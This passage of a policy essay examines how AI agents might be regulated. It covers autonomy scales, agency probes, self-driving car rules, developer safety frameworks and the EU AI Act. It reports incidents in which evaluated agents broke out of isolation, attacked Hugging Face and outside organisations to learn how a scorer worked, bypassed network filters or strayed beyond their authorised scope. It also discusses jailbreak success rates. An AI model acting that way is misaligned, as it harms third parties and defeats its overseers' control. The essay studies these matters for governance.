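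A law that refers to "level 3" would have to specify a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, lists several. One puts the AI as a consultant at level 2 and as a collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues put the user as a collaborator at level 2 and as a consultant at level 3. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, from A0 to A4, and does not claim that it is universal. At its top level, an agent may also delegate authority to subordinate agents, which matters when one agent can recruit hundreds of others. That scheme separates autonomy from permission, so an agent may take part in an action but need approval before it goes through. A legal limit would need to cover both autonomy and permission, because a level 4 agent that transfers money is much more dangerous than one that corrects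 spelling mistakes.

### Agency limits by sector

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that regulators limit a property inside the model, which it calls agency. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how firmly the system keeps to its own preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles).

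Boddy and Joseph propose to measure and adjust each of these with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe for independence, for example, would supply a direction *v* in that activity along which the model becomes more independent. To make the model less independent, the software would change the activity *h* at selected layers while the model runs:

h → h + αv, with α below zero

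A second probe would read the result, and the software would adjust α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. The units are set so that an α of 1 or −1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation.

If this worked, regulators could require developers to test an agent under adversarial conditions before release and show that it stays within its limit. They could set lower limits in sensitive sectors. In critical infrastructure, for instance, they might allow an agent little independence but a lot of persistence, so that it keeps working reliably. Boddy and Joseph also propose an absolute ceiling for all agents and insurance premiums that rise with agency. They argue that a deceptive agent would find it harder to fool a probe of its internal activity than a monitor that reads its output.

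They acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical validation, and it would be premature to write a number from such a probe into law. The sector limits are also hard to apply in practice. If a hospital and a games studio both used Mender to repair their booking systems, Harrow would have to know which customer was which and keep a separate setting for each.

### When the tools or prompts change

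A level assigned to a model alone would mean little, because the same model can be a level 1 agent in one company and a level 5 agent in another. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose therefore cover a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, and they give the examples of adding a tool that can alter a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Changing a prompt may have as much effect and be harder to notice. If a customer adds "treat routine connections as approved" to Mender's standing instructions, Mender may stop asking for approval altogether.

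Under the proposal, the developer would repeat the procedure after a change, with a quicker review for minor updates. That could work for an agent that one company builds and runs. But if each of Mender's 200,000 customers changed a tool or a standing instruction once a month, there would be 2.4 million changes a year to review.

A workable certificate would have to tolerate most of those changes. It could cover a fixed list of tools and an approval step that neither the customer nor the prompt can alter. Customers could then rewrite their prompts freely, and only a tool outside the list or a new version of the model would require another test. Many customers would dislike this limit on what they can build, but without a limit of this kind, the certificate would apply to an agent that is no longer in use.

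### California's permits and the Cruise suspension

The regulation of self-driving cars has already raised most of these issues. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before they apply to deploy vehicles commercially. By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. That August, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

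On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety agency without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company supplied the video the same day but never corrected the report, even in a later filing.

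The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The grounds, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED, the local public broadcaster, also reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. But Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and the DMV gave it a list of steps towards regaining its permits.

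California's Public Utilities Commission had jurisdiction that overlapped with the DMV's, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city had asked the commission to make companies meet safety requirements before letting them expand. After the suspension, the city urged the commission to reverse the expansion.

Fortune (2024) reported that the crash led to a purge of Cruise's leadership as well as the suspension, and that the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million fine over its omissions and offered to pay $75,000. In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

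California has since made its restrictions more precise. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require a safety case and, at each stage, 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. When a full suspension is unnecessary, the rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, let the department reduce a company's fleet, area or hours of operation, or require a person back in the vehicle. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, based on the manufacturer's data, that the problem is gone. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and a company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes.

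Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. By the same arithmetic as for failed hacking runs, a company that drives 50,000 miles without a crash has shown only that its cars probably crash less often than once in 16,700 miles, which would be a poor record for a human driver. The stages are useful mainly because the company has to keep reporting as its fleet grows, and the department can intervene while a problem is still small.

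### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain enacted a similar system in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act provides for certifying vehicles and their operators, including what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test for the vehicle. The Transport Secretary can authorise a vehicle only if satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally without a human watching the road. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

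An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and whether a person must be on hand to take over. It also names a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for its driving. In a policy brief on AI agents, the think tank interface describes this as a shift of liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer.

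Under the Act, the government also has powers over vehicles already on the road. It can demand information, order a company to correct a fault or compensate people, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information may commit a crime, and so may its senior managers. Such an offence is needed because a regulator with every other power can still act on a false account, as Cruise's report shows. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to judge how well these powers work.

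### What carries over to general-purpose agents

Several of these rules would suit AI agents with little change. California requires a manufacturer to define the conditions in which its vehicles are designed to drive, and to certify that they can't drive themselves outside the stated area. A developer could similarly limit Mender to a customer's own software and block it from industrial control systems. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a vehicle has autonomous functions that the manufacturer didn't disclose. A major change to the permit generally requires another 25,000 miles of testing for light vehicles. A law on agents could similarly require more testing when an agent is given a new tool.

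Naming one responsible company is harder. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes an autonomy scale for AI agents to help allocate liability and uses the British Act as its example, though it presents the analysis as preliminary. The approach works well where one company controls the software and has to approve changes to it. But when a customer has written Mender's prompts and attached half its tools, Harrow can reasonably say that it didn't build the agent that caused the harm.

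Road tests are also more representative of later use than tests of agents are. A self-driving taxi's next mile in San Francisco will probably resemble its last thousand, whereas an agent that has repaired 50,000 websites may next receive the password to a bank's payment system. Staged testing would therefore justify permitting an agent to do little beyond the kind of work it has already done. That would seriously limit a general-purpose product, because customers buy it to do tasks that nobody listed in advance.

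### Open-weight models

Cruise could take its taxis off the street because it owned and operated them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, since anyone can download the model and run it privately. If 10,000 people download it before a regulator orders a recall and 99% obey, the remaining 100 can still make as many copies as they like. They can also train away the model's refusals, delete the monitoring software and ignore the model's certificate.

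A regulator could still order websites to stop offering the model and cloud companies to stop running it. Since the largest models need expensive hardware, this would probably stop many casual users, but it would do little against a criminal group or a foreign government with its own computers.

Only a restriction imposed before a model's weights are published can reach every copy. A law could follow California's staged approach, for example by requiring a developer to offer a model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. An ordinary suspension would work during those months, and any serious incident could postpone publication. Researchers and small companies that rely on downloadable models would have to wait, and six months without a serious incident wouldn't prove the model safe. But the regulator would have some evidence from real use before publication,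 which is irreversible.

### Foreign developers

A government has more control over who uses a foreign model on its territory than over how the developer builds it. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act covers any company that places AI systems on the EU market, wherever the company is based. European authorities can have a product withdrawn and can ask online service providers to restrict access to its API. Developers with many European customers have good reason to comply, but those with no customers, staff or assets in Europe have much less. Determined users can also get around an access restriction by routing their connections through another country.

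Inspection is even weaker, because European market authorities can make unannounced visits, demand documents and, under some conditions, examine source code, but they can't enter a laboratory in California or Beijing. Any limit on internal use or training there depends on the developer's own government. The United States has an unusually strong position because several leading developers are based there, which is also why its nationality limit on Claude Fable 5 could reach users in other countries. If a foreign developer also publishes its weights, a regulator can do little through either the market or the API.

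### Harm before release

A limit on deployment takes effect when a product reaches customers, but in 2026 several agents caused harm during their developers' own tests. In the most serious case, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

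After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

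Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

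On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A ban on selling the OpenAI model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't selling it. A rule limiting the model to approved users would have failed for the same reason, and there were no customer copies to recall. Limits on Anthropic's customers would still have let the company run the same misconfigured evaluations. A law that restricts only deployment could increase the risk of such incidents, because developers would do more testing to qualify for release.

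The restrictions that could have helped are mostly mild ones applied inside the company. Before the July evaluation, an inspector could have tried to reach the internet and the other agents from inside the test environment. A cap of 50 copies would have kept 700 agents from joining a break-in, though a break-in would still have been possible. Monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover its part in the attack sooner than nine days after it started. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously, and this attack had ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

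The FRONTIER Act allows restrictions on internal use only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which a break-in at one company would probably not support. A rule about test conditions would need a much lower trigger, such as any evaluation of hacking ability with the safeguards off. It would also have to cover evaluators outside the companies, because agents went beyond their task in AISI's July tests too. An inspection before each such test might take a day or two and would have had a fair chance of finding the configuration mistakes at Anthropic.

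## Restrictions that developers impose on themselves

Apart from the June order against Claude Fable 5, most restrictions on leading AI agents in 2026 came from the companies that built them. A developer can order inspections before dangerous tests on its own computers today, while a law requiring them could take years to pass. Developers make these decisions under their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements that the frameworks share. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, though some American states have passed laws that make parts of a published framework enforceable.

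### From test to decision at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) appears to be the latest published version. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

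The framework is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far above the FRONTIER Act's, so an agent could be dangerous enough to fall under the bill but not the framework.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group considers all the evidence, not just the scores, and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as attacks by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final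 decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, much like an FDA drug committee, but it is less independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". FDA committees also vote in public, while OpenAI employees have to request a summary to learn what the group recommended.

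OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before a model rated High is released. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

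Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required staff to make a preliminary assessment of a model, then a comprehensive one if needed, before a "Capability Decision". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision together. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously.

The policy now relies on periodic Risk Reports. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need the trust's approval, according to Anthropic. The trust is a body outside management whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. This is a real improvement on letting management choose the reviewers, but the power to request a review does not allow the trust to stop a release, and its influence over management remains indirect.

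Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked" levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness. The company's own staff assess the model, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve a safety case before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

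On paper, this body has more power than OpenAI's advisory group because it approves releases instead of recommending them. Its power in practice depends on who appoints its members and whether senior management can overrule them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

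### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of its Critical threshold.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | The evidence was still preliminary | Keep its largest planned training run on hold, after a two-week pause in other training |
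| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | Restart the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Release it soon, with the strongest hacking features limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first restrictions the day after staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical capability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause was partly a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

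The evidence for the September finding was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, it attacked a well-defended browser and was able to run commands on the computer once a single file was opened.

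It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. Yet by 18 August some Astra training and evaluation met the new controls, while many other tasks remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI complied only if those controls amounted to a Critical standard rather than a first attempt at one. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Within four weeks, the company wrote the standard, judged that it had met the standard and began the release on 3 September. It may have been right at every step, but nobody outside the company had the power to check before the release.

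The decision also depended on how well the safeguards worked. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added filters and account monitoring, and it bases its case for release on all these safeguards together. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

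OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests that copied the conditions of the July incident, and Astra never did. Later that month, however, AISI reported that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task when its filters were off. An evaluator with a veto might have delayed the release over that result or accepted that the filters would stop such attacks in practice.

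OpenAI has since loosened its limit on access. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rated Critical, to selected customers it had vetted. It planned to admit all approved customers of the same programme within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so defenders have good reason to want it. But OpenAI sells the access while also vetting the customers and deciding how fast to add more.

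### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

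The problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's propensity to stray, for which the Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical threshold. The framework lists a model's tendency to undermine safeguards as a research category, and it requires the safeguards for a High or Critical model to withstand any such tendency that testers discover. OpenAI therefore had to judge how much straying was too much. A company can act on such a judgement more easily than a regulator, who would have to defend it in court. But unless OpenAI publishes the failure rate and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the same result would stop the next model.

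OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days soon after an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. It now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

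OpenAI wants written safety arguments before any major reinforcement-learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still writing the framework for them.

Development continued after one model was held back. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* already describes new protections in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that beat AISI's hardest test network in December.

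### Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, it made that promise conditional in version 3.0 of its policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

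The argument for the condition is that if Anthropic stops while an equally capable rival continues, the world still gets the dangerous model, from a company that may take less care. Anthropic would also lose customers, and with them some of the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. If it promised to stop regardless of what rivals do, it might break that promise the first time it applied, in which case a more modest promise would have been more honest.

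The publication Transformer headlined its coverage *The end of voluntary pauses*, which sums up the opposing worry. A pledge to pause is most valuable in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, but the new condition removes the pledge in that case. If several leading developers are about equally advanced, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under a rule like this. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

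Events since February partly support Anthropic. OpenAI paused twice without being sure what its rivals were doing, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. So developers will sometimes slow down without an unconditional pledge. But those pauses lasted between 11 days and six weeks, while a pause under Anthropic's original pledge would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. The critics are right that nothing has replaced that part of the pledge.

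### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The evaluators were to have the same access as employees.

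On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
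- Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators can get access to unreleased models, source code and training data, and can talk to staff. That is far more access than most outside evaluators have had. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more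 staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Von Arx's complaint matters because evaluators often learn what to look for from conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report that managers ignored a warning will probably not contact Apollo under those terms.

Apollo's terms for publication are better. It has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. To publish something it learned in conversation and can't confirm independently, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation, but it can report that OpenAI refused to give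 one. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad finding completely, but they don't let Apollo stop a training run, so its reports remain advisory.

### The White House accord and the joint commitment

OpenAI presents these evaluations as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

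By mid-October, the White House and some of the leading companies had also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

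A company that breaks its commitments in either document pays no fine and loses no licence. The president could criticise it or steer government business elsewhere, customers might leave, and Congress might respond with a binding law. These consequences could be serious for a company that depends on public trust, but they are unpredictable and depend partly on the company's relationship with the president at the time.

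### The case for self-restriction

A developer learns more about its models, and sooner, than anyone else. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra might be Critical, and only then announced that it would arrange for government agencies and outside groups to test the model. An agency that relied on published models would have learned about the danger after release.

Developers can also act faster than the government. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of its finding, while the American AI Security Act would give the government a month or two to review a model.

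The best argument for self-restriction is that developers can restrict training itself. Since August OpenAI has monitored all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A regulator would find it hard to design such a system from outside and harder to keep it up to date, and even under a strict law the developer's own staff would have to operate it.

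### The case against

The person who makes the final decision at OpenAI also answers for its revenue. Boeing's certification staff reported pressure even though they formally worked on the regulator's behalf, and OpenAI's advisers lack even that formal tie to a regulator. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. No court has tested that claim yet, and the public record can't settle it because it shows the restrictions OpenAI imposed but not any that its leadership may have rejected. Researchers could compare FDA committees' votes with the agency's decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the Safety Advisory Group.

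Competition can push even a well-intentioned company to release a flawed agent. Suppose Harrow, the fictional maker of Mender, and a rival each find a flaw in their own agent. Releasing it anyway costs a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost reputation. Postponing release for a month costs $5 million in sales. If only one company postpones, it also loses customers worth $25 million to the other.

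| | Rival postpones | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow postpones | Harrow loses $5 million | Harrow loses $30 million |
| Harrow releases | Harrow gains $5 million | Harrow loses $20 million |

Harrow does better by releasing than by waiting, whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position. So both release and lose $20 million each, although they would have lost only $5 million each if both had waited. A promise to wait changes this only if breaking it costs more than $10 million. Losing its reputation may cost a company that much, but this happens only if someone notices the breach, which is a good reason to have evaluators inside both companies.

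OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, show that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable for one company, but if every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

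OpenAI itself now argues that separate promises are not enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, complains that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. It proposes shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

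Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token of a text with *N* tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

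A company can revoke any rule it made for itself. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions in less than two years, and Anthropic revised its policy twice in the nine weeks after version 3.0. Frequent revision is often an improvement, since a threshold from 2024 may make little sense in 2026. But a company can also relax a rule just as it becomes burdensome. Anthropic needed no outsider's permission to weaken its pledge in February, and people who had relied on the pledge could do little but object.

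## How the EU AI Act turns an evaluation into a binding measure

The EU's AI Act gives developers duties that they cannot rewrite, unlike their own safety frameworks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its model and order the model off the European market. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of this work. The same institution therefore evaluates a model and decides what to do about it, although it can bring in outside experts to run the tests.

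These powers cover general-purpose AI models, which companies build chatbots and agents on. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider of such a model, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these harms.

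| Step | Who advises | Who decides | Risk for a provider that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | Commission, on whether to act | None yet |
| Request for information (91) | Scientific panel, which may ask for one | Commission | Fine |
| Evaluation (92) | Member states' board, appointed experts | AI Office on the evaluation, Commission on access | Fine |
| Structured dialogue (92 and 93) | Nobody formally | AI Office, on whether to start one | A formal request may follow |
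| Binding commitments (93) | Nobody formally | Commission, if the provider offers them | None for declining to offer any |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (93) | Experts, if they tested the model | Commission | Fine |
| Fine (101) | Nobody formally | Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | Enforced collection |

### From an alert to an evaluation

An evaluation can begin with a warning from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, it may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It must state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then choose to use its powers. The panel is therefore advisory, like an FDA committee, but it can raise a danger without being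 asked.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documents that providers must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. These requests are legally binding, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The next step is to test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the current text, the AI Office may do this on two grounds. It may check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert, without first asking for documents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as designed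 to escalate in sequence. The Commission will probably use them that way, but it could go straight to testing if a systemic risk were urgent.

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Board can't veto the evaluation. If the Commission appoints outside experts, they run the tests and report what they find, and the Commission judges how serious the risk is.

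### Why a "request" is binding

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. These requests are binding because Article 101 allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 also allows fines for providers that ignore a request for information, refuse access for an evaluation or break the Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

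The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out three kinds of measure, which the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- The provider complies with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU.
- The provider reduces a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- The provider restricts the model's availability on the market, withdraws it or recalls it.

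Oddly, the Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for safeguards, but not before it can ask for a recall. A court would probably still expect good evidence that a recall was necessary. The standard for safeguards is a serious concern, which tests can help establish, since a model's verified success on a test would support such a concern.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Suppose Harrow, the fictional maker of Mender, had trained its own large model, and an evaluation showed that the model could break into company networks. Harrow might offer to cut off customers who use the model to connect to outside machines without human approval. The Commission could make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If Harrow later broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

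Such a settlement is quicker than a contested order and draws on the company's knowledge of its own product. The Commission already settles cases this way under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. In December 2026 it dropped one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised among other things to make illegal content easier to report, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. But, as Christoph points out, providers may offer vague assurances. A commitment to "strengthen oversight", for example, would give inspectors little to check.

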